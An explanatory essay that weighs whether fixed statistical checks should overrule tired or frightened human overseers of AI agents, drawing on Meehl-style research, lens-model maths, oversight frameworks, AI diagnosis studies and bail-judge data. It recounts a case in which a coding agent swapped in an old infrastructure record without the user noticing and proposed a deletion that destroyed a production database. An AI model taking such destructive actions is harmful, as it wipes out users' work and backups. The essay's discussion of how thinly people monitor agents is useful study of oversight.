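# When statistical rules should overrule emotionally compromised human overseers of AI

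## The question and the argument for removing the human

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person authority to approve, stop or change what an AI system does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk. AI agents are programs built on language models that run commands as well as write text. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how developers commonly make these agents pause for a user's permission. But people oversee AI while tired, frightened, angry or under pressure from a boss. Psychologists have also long asked whether simple statistical rules predict better than experts, even calm ones. Some writers conclude that the higher the stakes, the less humans should be involved in the decision.

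In a hypothetical case, a hospital group's booking system has been down for forty minutes at 2:45 on a Sunday morning. An AI agent has traced the fault to a batch of duplicate servers and asks permission to delete them. A separate automated check, which compares every deletion with an inventory of live systems, returns "block" because the batch probably includes the bookings database. The engineer on call has slept for two hours, and her manager keeps phoning. She caused the last outage and dreads being blamed for another. The check has already raised two false alarms this week. She is fairly sure this is a third and wants to approve the deletion. Should she be able to override the check?

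Suppose instead that the check's output is "safe" but the engineer, still shaken by an old accident, refuses a repair that would restore the bookings. Anyone who takes away her authority to approve the dangerous deletion must also decide whether to take away her authority to refuse the harmless repair.

Most of this setting is close to real work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning for the team that runs Kiro, an AI coding tool. By 2:46 an agent had added a diagnosis and a recommended action to the ticket, and the engineer then had to read it, weigh it and type one sentence.

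In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes letting an AI agent delete the platform that hosts his online courses. On 26 February 2026, he was setting up a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers according to a file recording what exists. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he refused in order to save five or ten dollars a month. Late that evening, the agent unpacked an old copy of the file without his noticing, so the record now described the live course platform. The agent then proposed to clear up some duplicates by destroying everything on record. Grigorev thought "that looked logical" and let it run. He lost two and a half years of student work, along with the backups he had counted on, and Amazon's support staff needed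 24 hours to restore the work.

His accident differs from the engineer's dilemma in that no independent check disagreed with him and he was not feeling any strong emotion. When the interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* asked whether he had panicked, he said that at first he had not, and he admitted to overconfidence. The incident is therefore poor evidence about emotion, though it shows how much can depend on one approval.

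Such approvals are a shrinking part of how people supervise AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff at the leading companies review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. By their account, the remaining human role is mostly to set broad directions and make consequential yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The argument for removing the human applies most strongly to those yes-or-no decisions.

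### Rules, experts and the loop

A *statistical rule* is any fixed procedure, from a checklist to a trained model, that always gives the same prediction or decision for the same inputs. Older texts call such rules "mechanical" or "actuarial". The inventory check is an example. A language model that reviews an agent's commands fits the definition more loosely, because companies usually run these models with some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. *Expert judgment*, which older texts call "clinical", means combining information in one's head to reach a prediction, as the engineer does with the log, the error graph and her memory of this week's false alarms.

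She *overrides* the check if she sets its result aside and the deletion goes ahead. The check *overrules* her if its result stands against her wishes and her keystroke has no effect. Someone else decided weeks or months earlier that her keystroke would have no effect in such a case, so overruling always moves authority from one human to another as well as from a human to a machine.

How much the engineer's state of mind can matter depends on her role in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish roles by what happens if the person does nothing. When a human is *in the loop*, the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. When she is *on the loop*, the process runs by default while she watches, and she can stop or change it. The engineer whose approval the deletion needs is in the loop, however routine her sign-off has become, and if she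 freezes with fear, the deletion doesn't happen. If she instead has sixty seconds to veto it, she is on the loop, and the deletion goes ahead if she freezes.

A person *over the loop* does not intervene in individual decisions. She sets rules beforehand, such as which servers an agent may ever delete, and reviews results afterwards. Baum and Laux treat these as two forms of being on the loop, "anticipatory" and "asynchronous". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related category, "systemic oversight", in which people watch a system across many cases and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. A separate name is useful here because someone can write a list of protected servers at a calm time, when nobody is pressing her for a decision.

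One person can hold all of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes and picks its own route unless she objects. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for her to intervene, though she may have adjusted the braking thresholds in advance. Anyone proposing to remove the human therefore has to specify from which position.

### When an overseer is compromised

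An overseer is *emotionally compromised* when her emotional state makes her decisions worse than those she normally makes when calm, judged by her own goals. An overseer who is upset but decides as well as usual is not compromised. A poor overseer is not compromised merely because a statistical rule would have done better.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and they derive four conditions for an effective overseer. *Causal power* means that she can make a relevant difference, which she cannot do if the stop button is broken. *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about her situation, including which action would avert the danger. *Self-control* means that she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. *Fitting intentions* means that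 she wants to reduce the risks, with suitable regard for the other interests at stake. These conditions and effectiveness itself come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues call a person effective when she is effective enough for the context.

The scheme sorts real failures quite well. Grigorev had causal power, since he had already stopped the agent once that evening. Nothing in his account suggests that he lacked self-control or wished his students harm. But he lacked epistemic access because he did not know that the record had changed.

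The hospital engineer is in a different position. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken an overseer, and in their scheme it affects every condition except causal power. They do not discuss emotion by name, but their account extends easily to it. An engineer who feels dread can still use her keyboard and see the inventory on her screen. But dread can make waiting unbearable, so that she fails to control herself and presses the key even though she sees she ought to pause for ten minutes. Dread can also change what she is trying to achieve. If her aim has become to end the phone calls, or to avoid being the culprit twice, she may act deliberately and with full self-control, but her intentions no longer fit the job. Attachment can have the same effect. Kim, writing about the shutdown of AI systems, raises the worry that an operator who uses a system often enough becomes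 less able to tolerate its absence. Such an operator may not want to switch it off when the job requires it.

The division is not perfectly clean. A frightened person may read only half the log, and Sterz and colleagues themselves think that self-control often comes before the knowledge and the power to act. The division still matters when choosing a remedy, because better explanations and clearer screens help an overseer who lacks knowledge much more than one who has it but cannot wait, or who has started to want something else.

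Alarm and haste do not by themselves disqualify anyone, either. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a supervisor who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker, still has self-control. And some of the engineer's trouble would remain even if she were calm and rested. She needs the bookings back because restoring them is her ordinary job, but she is also supposed to guard against the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents routinely hold both roles, and Sterz and colleagues class such role conflicts as a threat to fitting intentions.

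### The removal argument

The case for taking the decision away from her has five steps.

1. Statistical rules predict at least as well as experts.
2. Strong emotion makes experts' decisions worse.
3. Therefore, when emotionally compromised overseers override a rule, decisions lose accuracy on average.
4. Oversight exists to secure accurate decisions.
5. Therefore the human should be removed from the decision where the stakes are highest.

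Writers who favour less human intervention tend to use only parts of this argument. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that decision makers should bind themselves in advance to defer to AI, but because they mistake hard cases for easy ones. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, wants the highest-stakes systems to depend less on ad hoc intervention but keeps human judgment in their design. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, bases his argument on human inattention, according to the technology news site The Next Web (2026). Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that run without waiting for people.

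The engineer's emotions matter less to the argument than they appear to. If a rule outperforms her even at her best, her state of mind tonight affects only by how much, and the case for removing her would be just as strong when she is calm. Her emotions become decisive when she would normally do at least as well as the rule, but fear or anger might make her do worse.

Testing whether rules outperform experts requires comparing them on the same cases, with known outcomes and a rule that nobody adjusts once the test has begun. If both have the same information, the test measures which combines facts better. At work, though, people often know things that the rule does not, sometimes by design. In the child-protection experiment that *Better Together?* (2025) describes, the agency gave its algorithm only past history and left information about current concerns to the workers. A rule could do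 better than experts on equal information and still do worse under working conditions, and the choice of who should have authority depends on performance under working conditions.

The best evidence on the claim about emotion would measure how accurately the same trained people do their own task when they are calm and when they are not. A study of students who watch a frightening film and then bet small sums is weak evidence about an engineer. The size of the effect also matters, because an engineer who gets somewhat worse under pressure may still be better than the statistical check.

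The step to overrides does not follow from the two claims before it, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no, so that whenever human and rule disagree exactly one of them is right. If the human overrides the rule in a share *q* of all cases, and is right in a share *h* of those, then overriding changes overall accuracy by

*q* × (2*h* − 1).

The overseer's accuracy across all cases does not appear in the formula. If a rule is right 90% of the time and she overrides it in 5% of cases, accuracy rises to 91% when she is right in 60% of her overrides and falls to 89% when she is right in 40%. An overseer who would be right only 80% of the time working alone could produce either result, depending on when she steps in. This argument therefore requires measuring *h* on bad nights.

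That requires a log of the rule's answer, what the human did, what state she was in and what happened next. The last entry is often missing, because an engineer who blocks a deletion never finds out whether it would have done harm. One way around this would be to plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the human reviewers override. Having the power to override is no substitute for this count. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that decision-makers in most high-stakes settings, including criminal justice, already have that power.

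What oversight is for is a legal and moral question that no experiment can settle. The relevant evidence is what the people who set it up were trying to protect and what the people subject to the decisions have reason to demand. The AI Act says the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from accuracy, which counts a needless ten-minute delay and a lost database as one error each. A rule that makes fewer mistakes than the engineer could still do more damage if its mistakes are catastrophic.

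The conclusion refers to high stakes, which are not part of any earlier step. To support it, rules would have to outperform humans even in the most serious cases, which are often rare, leaving few examples from which to build a rule. Removing the human would also have to work better than milder measures, such as handing the decision to a rested colleague, requiring a ten-minute pause, or letting the check block a deletion but never approve one. A trial that compares only the exhausted engineer and the check does not test these alternatives.

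## Why statistical rules often predict better than experts

The argument for removing the overseer starts from the claim that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made this claim famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Experts usually both collect information, for example by noticing in an interview that a patient's hands shake, and combine it into a prediction. Meehl separated these two jobs and asked whether, once the facts are known, a person who weighs them in her head predicts better or worse than a formula.

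A rule can depend heavily on human observation. In 1941, Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from patients' social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were highly interpretive judgments about character. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the scale was right about 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right about 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The scale used the kind of facts that psychiatrists gather every day and differed only in how it combined them.

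Meehl found about twenty such comparisons. Grove and Meehl report that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every one. In a typical study, published by Sarbin in 1943, an equation predicted college students' grades from an aptitude test and their school record. Counsellors had the same information, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and significantly less accurate for men.

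In the hospital case, the engineer may be the only person who remembers that a colleague renamed a server on Friday. Meehl's evidence is a reason to doubt how well she will weigh that memory against everything else on her screen, but it is no reason to ignore the memory.

### How large the advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those made by rules. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, their accuracy was similar.

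Grove and Meehl, who describe the same 136 studies, accepted only comparisons in which the experts and the rule predicted the same cases, so that neither side got easier ones. They also excluded some comparisons in which experts could decline to answer but the rule had to answer every time. In most of the studies, the experts had all the data the rule used and more, and the rule never had more data than the experts.

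Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. They found no obvious feature shared by the eight exceptions and attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information. Grove and colleagues later published ranges in which experts did better in 6% to 16% of studies, and the earlier count is the one most favourable to rules. The explanation for the exceptions is harder to accept if the share is as high as 16%.

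Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should count in the rule's favour, because rules usually cost less. That is reasonable for a parole office choosing between a form and a psychiatrist. It is less convincing for an overseer of AI, because taking away her authority may have drawbacks that aren't financial. The evidence that rules predict at least as well as experts is much stronger than the evidence that they predict better, which they did in fewer than half of the studies.

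Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. From 67 studies spanning 56 years, they took 92 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of the gap between practitioner and rule. The rules were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of 48 effects. The gap varied with what people were predicting, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available, so anyone applying the average to a new task should first check whether it holds there.

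*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared statistical rules with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
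| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Many of these experts knew the job and the organisation well, and often had more information about the applicants than the rule used. The experts' raw correlation exceeded the rule's in only one of the 25 samples, where teachers' ratings of 38 students reached 0.74, against 0.54 for the rule. Some of the rules had an unfair advantage, because a formula fitted to one group picks up chance patterns in that group and predicts less well for the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the rules' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not predict either one better.

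For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct for the correlations but sounds larger than the difference an employer would notice. Suppose an employer wants to predict which applicants will perform better than the median, and that predictions and performance together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The share of correct predictions is then ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and performance. Experts, with a correlation of 0.28, would be right about 59% of the time, and the rule, with a correlation of 0.44, about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The extra six points are worth having over thousands of applicants, though both the expert and the rule would still often be wrong about any single applicant.

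### The lens model

The *lens model*, which Kuncel and colleagues take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, offers the most useful explanation of why adding up a few numbers can beat an experienced person who has seen the same numbers. In this model, a judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores and interview ratings. Researchers find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome, and the one that best predicts the judge's own judgments. Comparing the two separates what she knows about the cues from how consistently she uses them.

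Her accuracy is then

*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

where

- *r*, her achievement, is the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- *Re*, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is low when the cues carry little information, however cleverly anyone uses them.
- *Rs*, cognitive control, is the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts those judgments. It is 1 if she always gives the cues the same weights.
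- *G*, mechanical knowledge, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if her usual weights resemble the best ones.
- *C*, unmodelled knowledge, is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to depart from her usual weights in the right direction.

The equation comes from putting outcomes and judgments on a standard scale and splitting each into a part that the cues explain and a remainder. By construction, neither remainder correlates with the cues, so the explained part of one can't correlate with the remainder of the other. That leaves the correlation between the two explained parts, which gives *G* · *Re* · *Rs*, and the correlation between the two remainders, which gives the term with *C*.

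For example, a judge with *G* = 0.95, *Re* = 0.70, *Rs* = 0.75 and *C* = 0 knows almost exactly how much each cue matters. Her achievement is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.50. A weighted sum that describes her own habits would use her slightly imperfect weights but apply them the same way every time, so *Rs* would become 1 and achievement would rise to 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. Correcting her weights as well would raise it only to 0.70, so nearly all of her loss comes from inconsistency. When judging whether a case falls in the better half, she would be right about 67% of the time, and the model of her would be right about 73% of the time.

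Inconsistency would be harmless, or even useful, if the judge departed from her usual weights for good reasons. For example, an interviewer might sense that one candidate's work history matters more than usual. In the example, *C* would have to reach about 0.35 for the judge to do as well as her own model. According to Kuncel and colleagues, measured values of *C* are typically zero or very small. But in studies where judges saw only the cues, they had no private information to contribute. A low *C* in such a study is evidence against their intuitions about the cues, but it does not show that an engineer who knows about a renamed server has nothing to add.

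Unwanted variation between judgments that should agree is often called *noise*. An engineer who would approve a deletion on Tuesday and refuse an identical one on Thursday is noisy, and so are two engineers who would answer differently on the same night. A fixed rule has no noise of the first kind. Noise lowers *Rs*, but a judge who follows a complicated but steady pattern that a weighted sum can't describe can also have a lower *Rs*. One way to tell the two apart is to give the judge the same case twice, without telling her, and see whether her answers match.

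Averaging several people's judgments also reduces noise. If four judges like the one in the example worked separately, used the same weights and had independent noise, their average judgment would reach a correlation of about 0.61. That is about two thirds of the model's gain over a single judge, and it keeps people in the decision. Four engineers who have all been awake since midnight and are getting calls from the same manager would not have independent noise, so averaging would help them less.

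The lens model's correlations do not capture constant bias, though, because they do not change if someone shifts every judgment by the same amount. An engineer who rates every deletion as 30 points more dangerous than it is could have a high *r* and still refuse nearly everything. Fear could distort her judgments in this way without making them less consistent.

### Models of judges and equal weights

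As the example suggests, there is an easy way to build a rule even when nobody has recorded any outcomes. You can ask an expert to judge a hundred cases, fit a weighted sum to her answers, and use the sum from then on. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The model of a psychologist's judgments was usually more accurate than the psychologist. Kuncel and colleagues call this one of the most striking findings of lens model research.

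But the gain in Goldberg's data was small. In figures the psychologist Robyn Dawes collected in 1979, the average judge reached a correlation of 0.28, the average model of a judge 0.31, and a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses 0.46. These psychologists lost much more accuracy by using the wrong weights than by being inconsistent, the reverse of the worked example. A rule that copies an expert's judgment also copies her mistakes about what matters, so it can be mediocre even though it is consistent.

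Dawes proposed giving every cue equal weight instead of looking for exact weights. He put the cues on a common scale, decided whether more of each was good or bad, and added them up. In a University of Illinois study where people predicted students' grades, the correlation with actual grades was 0.33 for the average judge, 0.50 for the average model of a judge and 0.60 for equal weights. Eight of the 25 comparisons that Kuncel and colleagues list also used equal weights, and the rule beat the assessors in all eight.

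A rule that weights its cues equally can predict almost as well as one with the best possible weights. Suppose two cues correlate with each other at 0.5, and the best rule gives the first twice the weight of the second. An equal-weight rule will still correlate with the best rule at about 0.98. If the best rule's predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.70, the equal-weight rule's correlate at about 0.69. But if someone gets the direction of the second cue wrong and subtracts it, that correlation falls to about 0.13. People contribute most by choosing relevant cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

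People used such rules long before Dawes explained them. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Grove and Meehl report that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. Doctors still assess newborns with the Apgar score, which gives zero, one or two points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

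Exact weights help when there are enough data to estimate them. In Grove and Meehl's review, formulas with fitted weights did better than plain sums of raw scores. But the hospital could write an equal-weight checklist for deletions this afternoon: one point if the server has had no traffic for a day, one if a tested backup exists, and one if its owner has confirmed that it is a duplicate. The checklist would apply an engineer's knowledge the same way at any hour.

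### Conditions and objections

These results depend on having a measurable outcome, such as parole violations, grades, or whether a deleted server was in use. Whether a company should release a new AI model is different, because people disagree about what would count as having been right. The relations between cues and outcome must also stay reasonably stable. Kuncel and colleagues point out that weighted sums tolerate changes in how much a cue matters, as long as the direction of its effect does not reverse.

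The rule also needs past cases that resemble the new one. Kuncel and colleagues think people exaggerate this difficulty, since an organisation with few cases can take weights from published research or ask several experts to set them. An organisation can build a rule this way, but it still needs outcomes to find out whether the rule works. The evidence from hiring and parole therefore applies poorly to rare decisions, such as whether to deploy a new AI model, and much better to frequent ones, such as requests to delete a server.

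In Grove and Meehl's review, neither experience nor professional training made much difference to how well people did against the rules. The people studied ranged from those with no experience of the task to highly trained medical specialists, so critics who have long complained that the experts were weak opponents are right about some of them. The review used the median comparison from each study, which means it describes typical experts against typical rules. Its findings may not apply to an organisation that can identify its best overseer or its best rule.

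A harder objection is that outcomes are often known for only some cases. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) starts with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considers long-term prisoners for parole once they have served half their maximum sentence. If the board keeps a man in prison, nobody learns whether he would have offended on parole. The same problem affects employers, who never see the work of applicants they reject, and researchers who study bail judges.

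Studying only the people whom experts selected can make the experts look worse than they are. If a parole board correctly identifies the most dangerous men and keeps them in prison, the data cover only the men it released. The board's ratings of those men differ little, so they predict little, and a rule looks good because it picks up differences that the board did not use. Kuncel and colleagues could not correct for such selection, and they argue that a correction would widen the rules' lead. That seems too confident where the experts' own ratings decided who was selected, because selection would then have weakened the experts' correlation more than the rule's. The objection is weaker for Sarbin's study, where the counsellors predicted the grades of students who had already enrolled.

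The experiments mostly gave experts the information they normally use. The counsellors, for example, had interviews and eight-page forms. Extra information may have hurt, since Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may pay too much attention to a candidate's personality or manner. But having extra documents is different from being free to phone a colleague and ask a crucial question. Meehl himself accepted that a rare, decisive fact such as a broken leg can justify setting a rule aside.

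The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a related doubt in his online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004). He notes that research on "fast and frugal" rules of thumb suggests people judge very well in conditions they are used to, and the experiments that favored statistical rules may have taken clinicians out of those conditions. He says he can't decide between the possible explanations, and he would like to see ordinary clinical judgment compared with statistical models on a representative sample of real cases.

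In the few medical studies that have compared diagnostic checklists with doctors' own judgment, the checklists have rarely been superior. More often, one method misses fewer sick patients and the other clears more people of the disease, probably because the two require different amounts of evidence for a diagnosis. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Similarly, an inventory check that blocks more deletions than the engineer would may be more cautious than she is but no better at identifying harmful deletions.

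Many professionals reply that they use both methods and see no conflict. Grove and Meehl disagree because a psychologist can learn from both interviews and statistics, but she still has to decide how to combine a given set of facts about one patient. The engineer faces the same problem more starkly, since she can't both delete the servers and keep them.

### AI against doctors in 2026

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. The gap in performance was far larger than those in the older literature. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more ordinary cases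 from emergency admission records, the system got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%.

Unlike Meehl's formulas, MAI-DxO also chooses what information to gather. It starts from a short summary of the case. Reuters reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that it then uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to choose questions and tests, revising its hypotheses as the results come in. It is a statistical rule only in the loose sense that applies to language models, but its results weaken the case for the old compromise in which people gather the information and a formula combines it.

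*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a diagnostic benchmark in which a program called the gatekeeper has the full case record and answers each question or test order. If the record contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper produces a realistic artificial one. Another program compares the final diagnosis with the documented one on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests ordered, so that a system can't improve its accuracy by ordering every test without also raising its recorded cost.

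The gap probably has different causes from those in the lens model. 박 (Park, 2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, writes that physicians without reference materials were 22% accurate on the hard cases. Looking things up raised their accuracy by about 14 points, which suggests that their errors came more from gaps in their knowledge of rare diseases than from inconsistency. The report also cites a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists and internists, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. The study therefore does not show how MAI-DxO would compare with those specialists or teams.

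The underlying models may also have been trained on some of the published cases, which would inflate the AI's score. This is less likely with the emergency records, because researchers can obtain them only after completing training and agreeing to restrictions on their use. On those records, which are much closer to a generalist's daily work, the system still led by more than 33 percentage points.

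Simulated cases leave out much of the information gathering that Meehl set aside. Somebody had already examined these patients and chosen which findings to write down. The gatekeeper can report that a patient's abdomen was tender, but nobody in the simulation has to press on it, or notice that the patient is frightened and hiding how much he drinks. Artificial test results are a further problem because a program generates plausible values that were never measured in a patient. Each case also has a documented diagnosis, whereas an emergency doctor also sees people who have nothing serious and people whose illness nobody ever identifies.

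In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model actual emergency cases at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to the claim that the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he noted that the model's task was to give a blinded second opinion on the possible diagnoses. It did not have to manage a patient in real time.

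Giving the right final answer is also easier than identifying the plausible ones early on. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 general-purpose models from 2025 on 29 standard cases. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An overseer often has to act at that earlier stage, with little information, and decide whether to wait for another test. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess that will try MAI-DxO on real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

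## What happens when people may override the rule

In most of the studies that followed Meehl, the expert judged the cases without seeing the rule's answers. An overseer who may override a rule sees its answer first and can accept it whenever she has nothing to add. The formula for overrides implies that the result then depends on how often she is right when she rejects that answer.

### Private information and noise

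In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) use simple notation to compare a judge with a statistical rule. The rule predicts from recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past arrests. The judge can use *X* too, but she also has *private information*, *U*, which nobody entered into the rule. Noise, ε, can also affect her decisions. It includes fatigue, a defendant's manner and anything else that sways her without telling her much about the outcome. When she uses *U* in a decision, she risks letting ε affect it too.

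A short calculation shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose the rule's error in a given case is *u* + *r*, where *u* is the part that her private information would correct and *r* is the part that nobody could foresee. She tries to correct the rule by *u*, but noise creeps in, so her actual correction is *u* + ε and the remaining error is *r* − ε. If all three quantities average zero and are unrelated to one another, the average squared error goes from Var(*u*) + Var(*r*) to Var(ε) + Var(*r*), where Var means the average squared size. Her correction therefore helps only if

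Var(*u*) > Var(ε).

Suppose the engineer's private facts would typically move the estimated risk of a deletion by 5 percentage points, while tiredness and worry typically move it by 8. Overriding the rule then raises the average squared error by 64 − 25 = 39, so she should have left the rule alone, even though what she knew was true and relevant. Overrides become harder to justify as rules improve, because a rule that uses more facts leaves her less to add, while tiredness and worry distort her estimate as much as before.

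### Bail judges and their risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this balance in a working court. The study, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main findings, covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law required these judges to release most people before trial and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

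For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The report also contained facts that the scores did not include, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and an officer's notes about mental illness or threats. Judges usually decided from this report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

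A fair comparison between judges and the rule first requires that the judges face similar defendants. This court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, and it lets them attribute differences in results between judges on comparable shifts to the judges themselves.

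Judges also differ in strictness. One who releases 75% of defendants may see less misconduct than one who releases 95%, even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the rule at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the rule but was stricter would have the same misconduct rate as the rule in this comparison.

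As in the parole studies, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues took all the defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. Some judges released nearly the whole group. Extending a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the rule recommended releasing. They repeated this for other score cutoffs to estimate the rule's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

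The result depends heavily on this step. Without any assumption about how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the rule could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the line did not have to extend far, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption least favourable to the rule about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the rule.

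In the main analysis, 90% of the judges did worse than the rule would have done at their own release rates, and the other 10% did better. Among the 90%, discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For nearly 70% of the judges, a lottery releasing the same number of people would have led to less misconduct.

The comparison with a lottery is the least certain result. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be less than half. The comparison also covers all of a judge's releases, including the many cases in which she followed the rule. Angelova and colleagues add that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everybody, since the rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%. The rate would have fallen, but because the judges released only 83% of defendants, the number of people who misbehaved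 would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

The finding that most judges did worse than the rule is much more robust. It barely changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which deals with the objection that some judges cared mainly about serious crime. The rule that outperformed them was only a simple points system, and a modern machine-learning model would have beaten about 95% of the judges.

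### What separated the better judges

The better judges did not override the rule less often than the others, and they had no more experience. Neither politics nor a law degree predicted which judges were better. Only a past career in the police did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups of judges also treated the facts in the rule almost identically. Angelova and colleagues used those facts to model each group's habits, as lens model research does, and the two models performed about equally well, though slightly worse than the rule. The better judges outperformed their model because they departed from their usual weights in the right direction, while the weaker judges fell short of theirs because their departures were random or worse. Sorting judges by their results guarantees part of this contrast, but it doesn't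 guarantee that the known facts would explain so little of it, which suggests that the contrast comes from private information.

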